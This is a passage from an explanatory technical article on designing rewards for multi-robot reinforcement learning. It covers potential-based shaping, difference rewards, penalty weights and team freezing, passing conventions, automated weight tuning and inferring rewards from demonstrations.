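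One potential favoured matching: it was 5 at the start, 10 in the risky state and 15 in the state the players reached by matching. A second potential was 15 in the state they reached by choosing different actions instead. All other states had a potential of 0, and γ was 1. The table shows the total shaping reward over the three steps of an episode, including the last, when the players leave the game and the potential returns to 0.

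| Outcome | Game reward | Shaping, good potential | Shaping, bad potential | Total under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Match** | 10 | 5 + 5 − 15 = −5 | 5 − 10 + 0 = −5 | 5 |
| **Choose different actions** | −10 | 5 − 10 + 0 = −5 | 5 + 5 − 15 = −5 | −15 |
| **Take the safe route** | 9 | −5 + 0 + 0 = −5 | −5 + 0 + 0 = −5 | 4 |

Every outcome loses 5, the potential of the starting state, so neither potential changes which outcome is best. The potentials did change what the players learned. Devlin and Kudenko ran 100 trials of 100,000 episodes with each set of players and measured their behaviour in the last 100 episodes.

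| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | best joint policy 72% of the time |
| Good potential | best joint policy 100% of the time |
| Bad potential | best joint policy 0% of the time; players took the safe route |
| Bonuses that were not potential-based | players settled on choosing different actions |

Good shaping also sped up learning. After 2,000 episodes, players with the good potential were more likely to use the best joint policy than unshaped players were at any point in training. Players with the bad potential settled on the safe route after about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped players took 29,000 to settle.

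The bad potential probably discouraged the whole risky route. If the potential is treated as an initial estimate, the players began by expecting the state they reached through different actions to be worth 15, so they tried it and lost 10. By the time they had corrected that estimate, the risky state may have looked worse than a guaranteed 9. Even so, they never settled on choosing different actions, as the theorem predicts for players that reach an equilibrium.

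In the last row, players received and kept bonuses of 5 for entering the starting state, 10 for the risky state and 30 for the state reached by choosing different actions. Excluding the 5 received in every case, the safe route earned 9, matching earned 10 + 10 = 20, and choosing different actions earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, so the bonuses made the worst outcome of the original game the best.

The last bonus changed the best outcome only because it was larger than 20. With a bonus of 15, the same number as in the bad potential, choosing different actions would have earned 10 + 15 − 10 = 15, still less than the 20 for matching. An ordinary bonus can therefore be safe if it is small enough, but the designer has to do this calculation for every outcome the robots might find.

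Devlin (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with a safe reward of 5, different learning settings and only 500 episodes. Players without shaping now learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. The potential that favoured matching raised this rate considerably, but the one that favoured different actions raised it even more. Devlin argues that this was because it drew the players into the risky state, where they had more chances to discover matching. A third potential, which favoured the safe route, always led the players to take that route.

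The same "bad" potential produced the worst results in one version of the game but outperformed the "good" one in the other. A designer can't reliably tell from a potential's description which equilibrium it will favour, so they need to train teams with several potentials and compare the teams' scores on the team metric.

### Shaping simulated footballers

In KeepAway, an exercise in the RoboCup football simulator, a team of keepers tries to keep possession of the ball within a small area while a team of takers, with one player fewer, tries to win it. Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko (2011), in *Multi-Agent, Reward Shaping for RoboCup KeepAway*, trained the takers against keepers that followed a hand-written program. Each taker repeatedly chose between tackling the keeper with the ball and marking another keeper. It lost 1 for every simulator cycle that the keepers held the ball and received 10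 when the takers won it.

The researchers tried two kinds of shaping, separately and together. Separation-based shaping used a potential to encourage the takers to spread out. Role-based shaping encouraged one taker to tackle and the others to mark, using potentials that depended on a player's action as well as its state. For the tackler, tackling had a potential of 2 and marking had 1. With γ = 1, switching from marking to tackling therefore added 1 to the reward, and switching back subtracted 1. Devlin multiplied these amounts by 5 when he used role-based shaping alone, and by 10 when he combined it with separation-based shaping.

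Devlin's thesis gives results for different team and pitch sizes, with 30 runs of each combination. "Better" means the takers won the ball sooner.

| Takers and keepers | Pitch | Effect of shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against 3 | 20 m or 30 m square | no significant difference |
| 2 against 3 | 40 m square | better at first, level after two hours of training, worse after eight |
| 2 against 3 | 50 m square | better for up to about eight hours, then level |
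| 3 against 4 | 40 m square | separation-based shaping clearly better at the end |
| 3 against 4 | 50 m square | all shaped teams better, separation-based best |
| 4 against 5 | 40 m square | separation-based better; the others reached the unshaped level sooner |
| 4 against 5 | 50 m square | separation-based clearly better |

On the two smallest pitches, the takers learned good policies quickly without shaping, so it helped little. On the 40 m pitch with two takers, shaping made them perform better early in training but worse at the end than they did without it. Whether shaping is worthwhile in that case depends on how much training time the designer has.

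Role-based shaping worked less well in larger teams because Devlin had designed it for two takers. With three or four, it encouraged several of them to mark keepers but not to stay with the same one, and they kept switching.

Devlin also trained keepers against hand-written takers on a 20 m pitch. The potential was the sum of the distances from the keeper nearest the ball to its two teammates. By the end of training, shaped keepers held the ball longer than unshaped ones. The evidence for this was clear with one set of sensor readings but weaker with another, where a difference as large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

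These experiments show that shaping can raise or lower a team's final performance, but not that the teams moved between equilibria. Nobody has listed KeepAway's equilibria, and some of the trained teams may not have reached one. In the coordination game, however, Devlin and Kudenko could check each outcome against the three that the theorem allows.

### Conditions that are easy to break

The added reward cancels out only if the potential is 0 at the end of every episode. Otherwise, the robot's return changes by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the first term depends on where the robot finishes. With γ = 0.99, about 0.7% of the final potential remains in the return after 500 steps, but 61% remains after 50. In KeepAway, where γ was 1, all of it would remain. A separation potential would then reward the takers for being far apart when they won the ball, and they could earn more reward by spreading out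 before they tackled.

Devlin recommends adding one last step to an end state with a potential of 0, which subtracts the robot's remaining potential from its reward. If a simulator stops an episode at a time limit and the learning program treats the limit as the end of the job, the potential should go to 0 there too. If the program instead adds an estimate of the reward the robot would have received afterwards, the potential should stay as it is, because that estimate already includes the later subtraction.

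The shaping term must also use the same discount factor as the learner. If the designer writes δΦ(s′) − Φ(s) while the robot discounts by γ, each arrival in a state s′ adds an extra reward of (δ − γ)Φ(s′) that never cancels. For example, between gates, the progress reward that Pasumarti and colleagues gave their racing drones in 2025 equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ = −d and d is the distance to the next gate, so δ = 1. Progress was the drones' main reward, so there was no separate goal to preserve. But if a designer added this term to another reward and used γ = 0.99, each step that ended at distance d would carry an extra penalty of 0.01d, and a drone might take a riskier route to get close to the gate sooner.

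When actions take different amounts of time, as tackling and marking do, the discount has to match the time each one took. For an action lasting Δt, Devlin gives the shaping term as

F(s, s′) = γ^Δt Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A third condition concerns potentials that change during training, for example because a program estimates them from the robots' experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that these still preserve the optimal policies and equilibria if

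F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the robot entered state s and t′ is the time at which it enters s′. When the robot leaves a state, it must pay back the potential that the state had when it arrived, not the current one. Suppose the potential near the ball is 3 when the robot approaches and falls to 1 before it leaves. With γ = 0.9, it receives 2.7 for approaching. If the program charges it only the new potential of 1 on the next step, discounted to 0.9, the robot keeps a profit of 1.8.

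To test this, Devlin and Kudenko gave the players in the coordination game a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time they entered a state. The shaping rewards were often larger than the game's own rewards, but the players still never settled on choosing different actions. In a maze with a single learner, random potentials slowed learning, but the learner still found the shortest route, which took 41 steps.

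Players in the coordination game also reached the best joint policy more often with random potentials than without shaping. The random potentials contained no information about the game, so they must have helped by changing what the players tried. An improvement after shaping is therefore weak evidence that the designer's advice was correct. Comparing the designer's potential with a random one of similar size would help to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of changed exploration.

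Most robots now learn with neural networks instead of tables. The telescoping sum still holds, because it doesn't depend on how a robot stores what it has learned. But a network may fail to find the best policy with or without shaping, and shaping changes the returns it has to predict. If a potential changes abruptly between similar states, or is hundreds of times as large as the reward for the job, errors in predicting the potential can hide the differences between actions, and even a single robot may end up with a different policy. Some programs cut off large negative rewards to steady learning. This also breaks the cancellation, because the negative shaping rewards no longer fully offset the positive ones.

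*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which studies a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct shaping rewards, which do not guarantee that the goal stays the same. Most studies that found faster learning with potentials used grid worlds or other simple systems. Potentials are therefore a well-understood way to keep the goal unchanged, but the evidence that they speed up learning is weaker for complex robots.

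### Combining potentials with difference rewards

Difference rewards make a shared reward less noisy, which potentials don't, but they don't indicate where to go. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues tried two ways of combining them in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2014).

The first, Counterfactual as Potential (CaP), keeps the shared reward and uses the team's score without robot i as that robot's potential:

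G(s′) + γG(s′₋ᵢ) − G(s₋ᵢ)

Counterfactual as Potential (CaP) takes its potential from the same calculation as a difference reward, so the designer doesn't have to supply any advice. Because the term it adds to the shared reward is potential-based, the game has the same equilibria as it would with the shared reward alone.

The second, Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping (DRiP), starts from the difference reward and adds a potential that the designer writes:

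G(s′) − G(s′₋ᵢ) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

DRiP keeps the equilibria of the game with difference rewards. When the program calculates the counterfactual one step at a time, these equilibria may differ from those under the shared reward.

The first test of both was a crowding problem in which 100 agents chose among five sections of a beach. A section with x visitors scored x × e^(−x/7), which is highest when x is 7. Spreading the agents evenly gives a total score of about 5.7. The best plan scores about 10.3 by sending 7 agents to each of four sections and the other 72 to the fifth.

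When the agents had a single move, teams using DRiP settled 23.8 times faster than teams using the difference reward alone. Devlin and colleagues counted a team as settled after ten consecutive episodes within 5% of its final average. But the potential in this test assigned every agent to its place in the best plan, so the designer had already solved the problem. A potential that drew agents to slightly overcrowded sections made the final result worse than using no potential.

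When the agents had one move, CaP did better than the shared reward alone but worse than the shared reward with the designer's potential. When they had five moves, adding the designer's potential to the shared reward helped much less, and CaP did better than that combination. DRiP performed best in both versions.

The reason CaP helped is less clear. In these tests, an agent's move didn't affect where the others went on the same step, so CaP's potential couldn't directly show whether that move was good. Devlin and colleagues suggest that CaP encourages agents to be in states where the others do well, but they didn't test this separately from the effect of changed exploration.

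The other headline figure, a 196% improvement over the difference reward alone, comes from a 100-by-100 grid. Four agents started near the centre and had to observe four sites near the corners, one worth five times as much as each of the others. DRiP's potential was an agent's distance from the centre, which pointed the agents towards the corners but didn't identify the valuable site. The difference reward alone did worse on this grid than an individual reward, but DRiP beat the individual reward with or without the same potential added.

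Devlin and colleagues recommend DRiP when performance matters most, and CaP when the designer needs to preserve the original equilibria. They advise against using both at once, because both contain the same information about how the team would score without a given robot, and because the combination usually did worse than difference rewards alone in the researchers' tests.

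## Setting penalties and weights

Potential-based shaping guides robots without changing their goal, but a collision penalty has to change it. The designer wants the robots to give up some speed for safety, and has to decide how much. Most designers do this with a weighted sum:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_K f_K

Each fₖ measures one thing, such as progress, arrival, a collision, energy use or distance from a teammate. Its weight wₖ sets how much it counts, and is negative for a penalty. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the best policies unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. The ratio of two weights sets how much of one quantity offsets a given amount of the other in the total reward.

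The reward in *Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2023) is typical. A robot that reaches its goal receives 300 minus 100 times the ratio of its path length to the straight-line distance. It loses 100 for a collision and 5 for turning more than 45° between one step and the next. A straight path therefore earns 200 and a path twice as long earns 100, a loss equal to that from one collision or 20 sharp turns. A designer might accept the values −100 and −5 on their own but object to these trade-offs.

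The relative weight of penalties can also change with the size of the team. *One for All, All for One* (2026), which plans paths for several agents in a maze, averages its penalty for close approaches over all pairs of agents. Two agents make one pair and eight make 28, so the same close approach adds 1/28 as much penalty in the larger team. The path penalties do not shrink in this way, because each agent receives its own.

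### One reward, term by term

In *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Su and Aouf (2026) used a reward with many terms to train two simulated drones to fly through mazes to different goals without communicating.

| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress** | reward for beating the drone's closest distance to its goal so far; penalty for the distance remaining | head for the goal without delay |
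| **Corridor allowance** | refund of part of the distance penalty, plus a small reward, while walls hide the goal | keep going through a detour |
| **Novelty** | reward that shrinks each time the drone returns to a cell | explore |
| **Loop penalty** | penalty for visiting too few different cells recently | stop circling |
| **Proximity penalty** | penalty that grows as an obstacle gets closer | keep clear of walls |
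| **Heading and stagnation** | reward for flying towards a visible goal; penalty for hovering, repeating a route or wandering | escape dead ends |
| **Collision and arrival** | penalty for hitting something; bonuses at three stages of the approach | arrive safely |
| **Synchronisation** | reward based on the progress of the drone that is further behind; penalty for the gap between the drones | advance together |
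| **Arrival gap** | penalty for the time between the two arrivals | arrive together |
| **Team events** | bonuses when both drones make progress, get near their goals or arrive; penalty for a team collision | finish as a team |

The loop penalty is w max(0, ρ₀ − ρ), where ρ₀ is a target and ρ is the number of different cells among the drone's recent positions, divided by the number of those positions. If ρ₀ is 0.5 and a drone's last 16 positions covered four cells, ρ is 0.25 and the drone loses 0.25w. The synchronisation reward depends on the lower of the two drones' progress scores. If one drone has covered 90% of its route and the other 30%, the first drone cannot raise this reward by flying further.

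Some of these terms conflict. A drone that stops short of its goal to let its partner catch up reduces the arrival gap, but it incurs penalties for entering no new cells and for the distance remaining. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the weights, which Su and Aouf do not report. They also did not test the team with individual reward terms removed, so their experiments can't show which term produced which behaviour.

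In one maze, both drones reached their goals in 80% of test episodes, compared with 50% for the same learning algorithm without the researchers' additions. These included stored demonstrations and a program that took control of stuck drones, so the reward may have contributed little to the improvement.

### How a penalty can freeze a team

In an invented example, a robot receives a reward of 10 for crossing a doorway without a collision, a penalty of C for colliding, and 0 for waiting. If the chance of a collision is p, crossing earns an average of 10(1 − p) − pC, which is better than waiting only when C is below 10(1 − p)/p.

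| Collision risk | Crossing is worthwhile if C is below |
|---|---|
| 30%, early in training | 23.3 |
| 10% | 90 |
| 2%, after training | 490 |

At C = 25, an untrained robot with a 30% risk earns an average of 7 − 7.5 = −0.5 for crossing, so it learns to wait. A trained robot with a 2% risk would earn 9.8 − 0.5 = 9.3. But the robots can reduce their risk only by practising, which they stop doing once they learn to wait.

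How long the team stays frozen depends on the cause of the collisions. If robots collide only when two enter the doorway at once, crossing becomes safe once the others wait, and a robot that still explores can discover this. If they collide because they steer badly and hit the door frame, the risk stays at 30% however long the others wait.

A shared reward can make freezing more likely. If two robots collide and each loses C, the team's total falls by 2C. A robot that receives this total should cross only if C is below 11.7, half the earlier limit.

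In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, Díez and Aznar (2026) trained simulated wheeled robots to explore a corridor using cameras. Their final reward gave a robot 5 for moving forward and 0.5 for turning, and subtracted 1 for stopping and 10 for a collision. In pilot runs with a weaker collision penalty, the robots drove recklessly. When the penalty for stopping was too small, they stood still rather than enter unfamiliar areas, and when the reward for turning was too large, they spun on the spot.

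A simple calculation shows why the balance is delicate. Suppose a robot considers only the next step, turning is safe, and the collision penalty replaces the reward for moving forward. The first row of the table uses Díez and Aznar's final values, and the other two use invented values.

| Reward for turning | Loss for a collision | Turning is better when the risk ahead exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 30% |
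| 0.5 | 5 | 45% |
| 4 | 10 | 7% |

Su and Aouf's drones also became too cautious when trained without stored demonstrations of successful flights. They collided less often than the other reduced versions for most of training, but almost never reached their goals together in the first 800 episodes. Su and Aouf attribute this to conservative exploration. The result suggests that demonstrations can help a team get past the stage where collisions make every attempt score poorly.

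A team can stop moving because the penalty is too high or because its robots are deadlocked, each blocking the other's way even though they would gain by moving. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, found that learned policies handled deadlocks better than fixed rules in complex, congested layouts. Where robots had plenty of room, the rules remained competitive and needed less computing. An engineer can distinguish the two problems by clearing the way for one robot. A deadlocked robot will drive on, while one that has learned to avoid collisions by staying still may not move.

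The designer can prevent freezing by raising the penalty C gradually. At C = 10, crossing with a 30% risk has an expected reward of 4, so the robots practise crossing. Once the risk has fallen to 10%, the designer can raise C to 25 and the expected reward is still 6.5. Intermediate rewards help in a similar way. *DenseCAvoid* (2020), a method for steering a robot through crowds without freezing, gives 10 for reaching a waypoint and 20 for reaching the goal, with a penalty of 20 for a collision.

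Penalising robots for waiting is simpler but less precise. In the doorway example, a waiting penalty of 1 would make crossing at C = 25 (−0.5) better than waiting (−1). But the same penalty would apply to a robot that was right to give way.

### Penalties that set a passing side

Two robots that meet head-on can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right. A reward for reaching the goal quickly and safely doesn't favour either convention. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) used a small penalty to choose between them.

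To make robots keep right, the researchers penalised a robot when another was approaching within a rectangle ahead of it and to its right. The rectangle began 1 m ahead of the robot and was 3 m long and 2 m wide. The robot could avoid this penalty by moving right, so that the other robot passed on its left. Similar regions covered crossing paths and overtaking. They trained one policy without these penalties, one with the penalties for keeping right and one with the mirror image of those penalties. The table shows the results of 200 random tests with two simulated robots.

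| Training reward | Right-handed passing | Right-handed crossing | Right-handed overtaking | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No passing-side penalty** | 90% | 68% | 37% | 0.27 s |
| **Left-handed penalty** | 2% | 15% | 14% | 0.30 s |
| **Right-handed penalty** | 98% | 85% | 83% | 0.31 s |

"Right-handed" overtaking means passing the slower robot on its left, as on a road where traffic keeps right. "Extra time" is the delay compared with driving straight to the goal at the robot's preferred speed.

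The robots developed a preference even without the penalty, but it mixed the two sets of rules. Chen and colleagues had found in an earlier version of their method that such preferences depended largely on the network's starting values and the random training cases. The penalty let the designer choose the convention, but it added 0.03 or 0.04 seconds per trip. The robots still broke the convention when keeping to the correct side would have required too long a detour. A larger penalty would make them follow it more strictly, but their trips would take longer.

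This penalty is more selective than the one suggested earlier for the two-robot doorway, which made one robot wait even when the doorway was empty. It applies only when another robot is approaching on the wrong side. The exact boundaries of the region hardly affected the final behaviour. Shrinking the region by 30% led to the same convention but increased the training needed from 700 to 1,250 episodes. Larger regions could make training unstable.

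The penalty alone was not enough, because the robots also had to try passing on the other side. Random changes to single actions rarely turned a whole left-hand pass into a right-hand one. The researchers therefore added mirror images of some of the robots' paths to the training data. Without these, some policies still passed on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes.

Chen and colleagues then tested the right-handed policy on a real robot among pedestrians. It completed ten trips at about walking speed, generally kept to the convention, and never needed its safety driver to intervene. The test involved only one robot, so it doesn't show that a team of real robots would follow the convention among themselves. *SRL-ORCA* (2023) later used the same idea with a differently shaped penalty region, which is 1.5 times as wide on each robot's right as on its left and has a tail behind the robot's right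 side to discourage overtaking there.

### Spacing rewards and roles

A term based on the distance between robots can also influence how they divide up the work. O'Flynn and Šiljak (2025), in *Emergence of Roles in Robotic Teams with Model Sharing and Limited Communication*, simulated five robots that competed with five adversaries to collect resources on a 100-by-100 grid. The adversaries always went for the nearest resource they could see. When a robot collected a resource, its reward was

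R = R_c [1 + w_e Σ(1 − dₑ/D) + w_a Σ(dₐ/D)]

Here R_c is the basic reward for the resource, dₑ is the distance to an adversary, dₐ is the distance to a teammate, and D is the greatest possible distance. The first sum favours collecting near adversaries, which takes resources away from them, and the second favours collecting far from teammates. The robot receives both bonuses only when it collects something, so it can't earn them by waiting in a distant corner.

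The bonuses can still exceed the reward for the resource. If both weights are 1 and every other robot is at half the maximum distance, the five adversaries add 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and the four teammates add 4 × 0.5 = 2. The robot then receives 5.5R_c, of which less than a fifth is for the resource. More robots on either side would reduce that share further, unless the designer averaged the distances instead of adding them.

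One robot received 78.64% of its reward from the bonus for distance from teammates, while the others' rewards were spread more evenly across sources. O'Flynn and Šiljak interpret this robot as an explorer and the others as a mix of explorers and disruptors. But the evidence that the reward created these roles is weak. Only one robot learned, and the other four used copies of its network with random changes, which could have made them behave differently under any reward. O'Flynn and Šiljak also did not train a team without the distance bonus.

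### Seven rewards for the same team

Ševčík's bachelor's thesis, *Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives a more systematic comparison, though in a video game rather than with robots. Two knights and two archers defend the bottom of the screen against waves of zombies. Knights fight at close range and archers shoot from a distance. Some zombies carry shields that only a knight can break.

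Ševčík trained teams under seven reward functions, using five random seeds for each and keeping every other setting the same. All seven rewarded an agent for its own kills, and six of them also changed how those rewards were shared or added something else. An episode could last up to 900 steps, and a longer episode meant the team had held out longer.

| Reward | Change to the basic kill reward | Average length | Typical behaviour |
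|---|---|---|---|
| **Survival** | small reward for each step, larger when more teammates are alive; loss of 2 when a teammate dies | 701 | knights in front, archers well behind |
| **Shared Reward** | half of each kill reward split among attacking agents | 609 | roles far apart, knights aggressive |
| **Coalition** | extra reward for teammates close to a kill | 583 | tight, mixed group |
| **Baseline** | none | 556 | knights mostly in front |
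| **Egalitarian** | penalty for unequal experience points; bonus when the weakest agent gets a kill | 553 | archers often idle |
| **Zero-Sum** | bonus for the killer, paid for by its teammates | 534 | much like Baseline |
| **Territorial** | each role rewarded for staying and killing in its own half | 432 | intended split breaks down |

Ševčík concludes that the rewards determined the form of cooperation but not whether it arose. The baseline team also kept its knights in front, although it received no reward for formation or teamwork. Ševčík attributes this to the task, in which archers need knights to break shields. The formation alone is weak evidence of cooperation, because a knight has to approach an enemy to hit it while an archer does not. But when Ševčík combined archers trained under one reward with knights trained under another, 41 of the 42 mixed teams survived for less time than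 the average of the two teams they were drawn from. This suggests that the agents had adapted to their partners.

A term added to the reward can conflict with the team's task. The Territorial reward penalised knights for leaving their half of the screen, but shielded zombies appeared in both halves. The Egalitarian reward produced the most equal distribution of experience points but the worst survival rate for archers. In both cases, a designer who checked only the behaviour that the extra term rewarded would have missed the problem.

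The success of the Survival reward is less surprising, because it rewards almost the same thing that episode length measures. It could also have encouraged the agents to hide, but its weight was small. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted survival rewards over an agent's lifetime total at most 0.025 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.5, which is less than the 3 points for killing a boss.

The best reward also depended on the rules. When Ševčík let archers break shields too, the Shared Reward team lasted longest, at 668 steps, and the Survival team fell to 573. The comparison covers one game, one learning algorithm and four agents, and it tests different kinds of reward more than different weights on the same terms. But it shows that a reward that works well for one version of a task may not be the best for another.

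### When no set of weights gives the right compromise

A weighted sum can also fail because no choice of weights produces the behaviour people want. The table lists three hypothetical ways a team of warehouse robots could drive.

| Driving style | Deliveries per hour | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 6 |
| Medium | 18 | 3 |
| Slow | 10 | 0 |

If each delivery adds 1 to the score and each collision subtracts w, fast driving scores 30 − 6w, medium driving 18 − 3w and slow driving 10. Fast driving is best when w is below 3.33, and slow driving is best above it. Medium driving beats slow only when w is below 2.67 and beats fast only when w is above 4, so no value of w makes it the best of the three. A team that maximises this score will therefore never choose medium driving, even though a manager who accepts at most four collisions in any hour would.

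Alternating between fast and slow hours would average 20 deliveries and three collisions an hour, which is better than medium driving. But half of the hours would have six collisions, so this would not satisfy the manager either.

Multi-objective methods keep the returns for deliveries and collisions separate. They aim to produce a range of policies in which no policy is worse than another on every measure, and people choose among them after seeing the results. They can also use a score that isn't a weighted sum, such as the larger of the number of deliveries below 30 and four times the number of collisions. Lower is better, so medium driving is best with a score of 12, compared with 20 for slow and 24 for fast. But this score depends on totals for the whole hour, so the program can't calculate it by adding up separate rewards for each step.

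Another approach is to set a limit on collisions and let the training program adjust the penalty. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent a penalty weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. The agent's cost c is the average number of teammates that are too close to it at each step. In its usual form, the rule for updating the weight is

λ ← λ + η(c − c_max), with λ kept between 0 and λ_max

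where c_max is the limit and η controls how quickly the weight changes. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below it. The designer therefore specifies an acceptable collision rate instead of guessing the price of a collision.

This can also help a frozen team. If the robots stop moving and c falls below the limit, the penalty shrinks until crossing is worthwhile again. This doesn't work when the limit is zero, as in that paper's example, because c can't fall below zero. The penalty then never shrinks, and continued collisions raise it to λ_max, where it acts like a fixed penalty. The researchers vary λ_max to explore different trade-offs between covering an area and avoiding collisions.

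An adjustable penalty doesn't guarantee safety, since robots can exceed the limit during training and in individual episodes afterwards. If robots must never perform a certain action, the designer needs a separate controller that blocks it. An adjustable penalty also doesn't solve the warehouse problem. With a limit of four collisions per hour, λ rises while the team drives fast and falls while it drives slowly, so the team may keep switching between fast and slow driving.

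Designers can also apply limits outside the reward. Su and Aouf moved their drones on to harder mazes only when the success rate was high enough and the collision rate was low enough. For one maze, the collision limit was 40% of episodes, and the final team collided in exactly 40% of its 20 tests. A limit like this stops a team from advancing through reckless flying, but only if it is strict enough.

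### Choosing weights in practice

Trying every combination of weights is rarely possible. Su and Aouf's reward has at least 13 weights, not counting the sizes of its collision penalties and arrival bonuses. With five values for each weight, there would be about 1.2 billion combinations (5¹³). Changing one weight at a time from a starting point requires only 53 settings, but it can miss cases where the effect of one weight depends on another.

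Díez and Aznar used a pilot phase to find their four rewards. They tried alternatives, discarded those that produced reckless, stationary or spinning robots, and gave only the remaining design the expensive full training. A program can also search for weights automatically, but the same checks apply. An engineer could organise a sweep as follows:

1. Choose the team metric and safety limits before training. Record deliveries, collisions and time spent standing still separately from the reward.
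2. Run an untrained team and record the total of each term before weighting. Set starting weights by deciding how many deliveries one collision should cancel out.
3. Use the measured collision rate to check whether attempting the job is worth more than waiting. If it isn't, lower the penalty at first or make the task easier.
4. Vary one weight at a time over a wide range, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, using short training runs with several random seeds.
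5. Test weights that are likely to affect each other together, such as those for collisions and delay. Five values of each with three seeds make 75 runs.
6. Train the most promising settings in full, with at least five seeds each. Plot deliveries against collisions and discard any setting that breaks a limit.
7. Test the chosen team on new starting positions and floor plans, because the best of many results is likely to have benefited from luck.

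The engineer should not compare settings by their total reward, because changing the weights changes the scale of that total. Doubling the reward for each delivery can raise the total even if the team makes no more deliveries.

Several seeds are necessary because results can vary more between seeds than they do when a weight is changed. In Ševčík's comparison, the Baseline and Zero-Sum averages differed by 22 steps, while the standard deviation between Zero-Sum seeds was 81. With only one run of each, the order could easily have been reversed.

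After a short pilot run, an engineer may also reject a good setting because the team learns slowly under it. In a pilot of 1,000 episodes, Chen and colleagues' original penalty region would have looked better than the smaller one, although both led to the same behaviour in the end. Before discarding a setting, the engineer should check whether the team is still improving. It is safer to reject a team that has stopped moving for hundreds of episodes than one whose deliveries are still rising.

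## Having rewards written or tuned by machine

An engineer who sweeps weights by hand trains a team, studies the result and changes the reward. A program can run the same cycle. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such programs on single robots, describes their aim as finding

R* = argmax E[F(π_R)], over all the rewards R that the program may try

Here π_R is the policy learned under reward R, and F is a selection score that measures how well that policy does the job. Training under R is the inner loop, and the search for a better R is the outer loop. The robots learn only from R, and the program uses F to choose which rewards to keep.

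### Tuning weights while the team trains

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, tuned rewards for simulated two-a-side football. Each player learned from its own weighted sum of four rewards: for scoring, for conceding (a penalty), for its speed towards the ball, and for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. In the most elaborate version, each reward also had its own discount factor. The method, population-based training, works as follows:

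1. Give each of 32 players randomly chosen weights and other settings.
2. Draw four players at random for each match, and let each learn from its own weighted reward.
3. Update the players' ratings from the match results alone.
4. If a player's rating gives it less than a 47% chance of beating another, copy the better player's network and settings into it.
5. Change the copied settings slightly at random and carry on training.

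The outer loop can correct for a flawed reward, such as the one for approaching the ball. That reward isn't potential-based, because there is no penalty for moving away, so a player could keep collecting it by running back and forth. That player would also have a reason not to score, because matches ended at the first goal. But it would win few matches, so the program would eventually replace it with a copy of a better player.

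In the experiment, the relative weight on approaching the ball fell quickly. The weight on conceding goals fell towards zero, then rose again late in training, as the players learned first to score and then to defend.

The players also learned to pass, although no reward was specifically for passing. Liu and colleagues tested this by placing two opponents in front of a player with the ball and a teammate to its left or right. After 5 billion training steps, the players completed 0 passes in 100 episodes with the teammate on one side and 31 with it on the other. After 80 billion steps, they completed 76 and 56, respectively.

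The experiment doesn't show how much the tuned weights contributed, because the program also adjusted learning rates and other settings, and the researchers did not test the same shaping rewards with fixed weights. The method also needs a simulator, since 80 billion steps at 20 steps per second is about 127 years of play. People still have to write the reward terms and choose the selection score.

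Adding reward terms can make the search for good weights harder. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), extra rewards meant to encourage coordination made teams worse overall, and the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. The program had trouble tuning the larger set of weights, possibly because its population had only 16 players.

### Inferring a reward from examples

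When people can show what they want but can't write a reward for it, a program can try to infer one. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program records an expert's observations and actions, proposes a reward, and trains robots with it. It then adjusts the reward to favour the expert's behaviour over the robots', retrains the robots, and repeats these two steps until the behaviours are hard to tell apart. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems* (2016) simplifies this for swarms of identical robots by looking for a single local reward that explains the whole swarm's behaviour.

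Inferring a reward from demonstrations is difficult because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of 0 for everything fits any demonstration, because it makes every policy equally good. Doubling a reward that fits, or adding a potential-based shaping term to it, gives another reward that fits.

Some of these rewards lead to different behaviour in new situations. Suppose the demonstrations show robot 1 waiting at a narrow doorway whenever robot 2 goes through. Either a penalty for collisions or a penalty for entering the doorway at all would explain this. If robot 2 breaks down elsewhere and the doorway stays empty, robot 1 will go through under the collision penalty but may wait forever under the doorway penalty. The demonstrations would need to show what robot 1 does at an empty doorway to distinguish the two penalties.

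*LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested inverse reinforcement learning on 30 simulated robots that had to spread out inside shapes such as letters. The reward was inferred from 1.5 million pairs of observations and actions supplied by a hand-written controller. Across the 26 letters, robots trained with the inferred reward covered an average of 54.1% of the target area, compared with 58.2% for the hand-written controller and 56.3% for robots trained with a hand-written reward. They also collided, and they spread out less evenly.

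A program can also learn from comparisons. It gives each state s a score σ(s), and adjusts the scores to fit people's judgments about which of two states is better:

P(s′ preferred to s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(σ(s′) − σ(s)))

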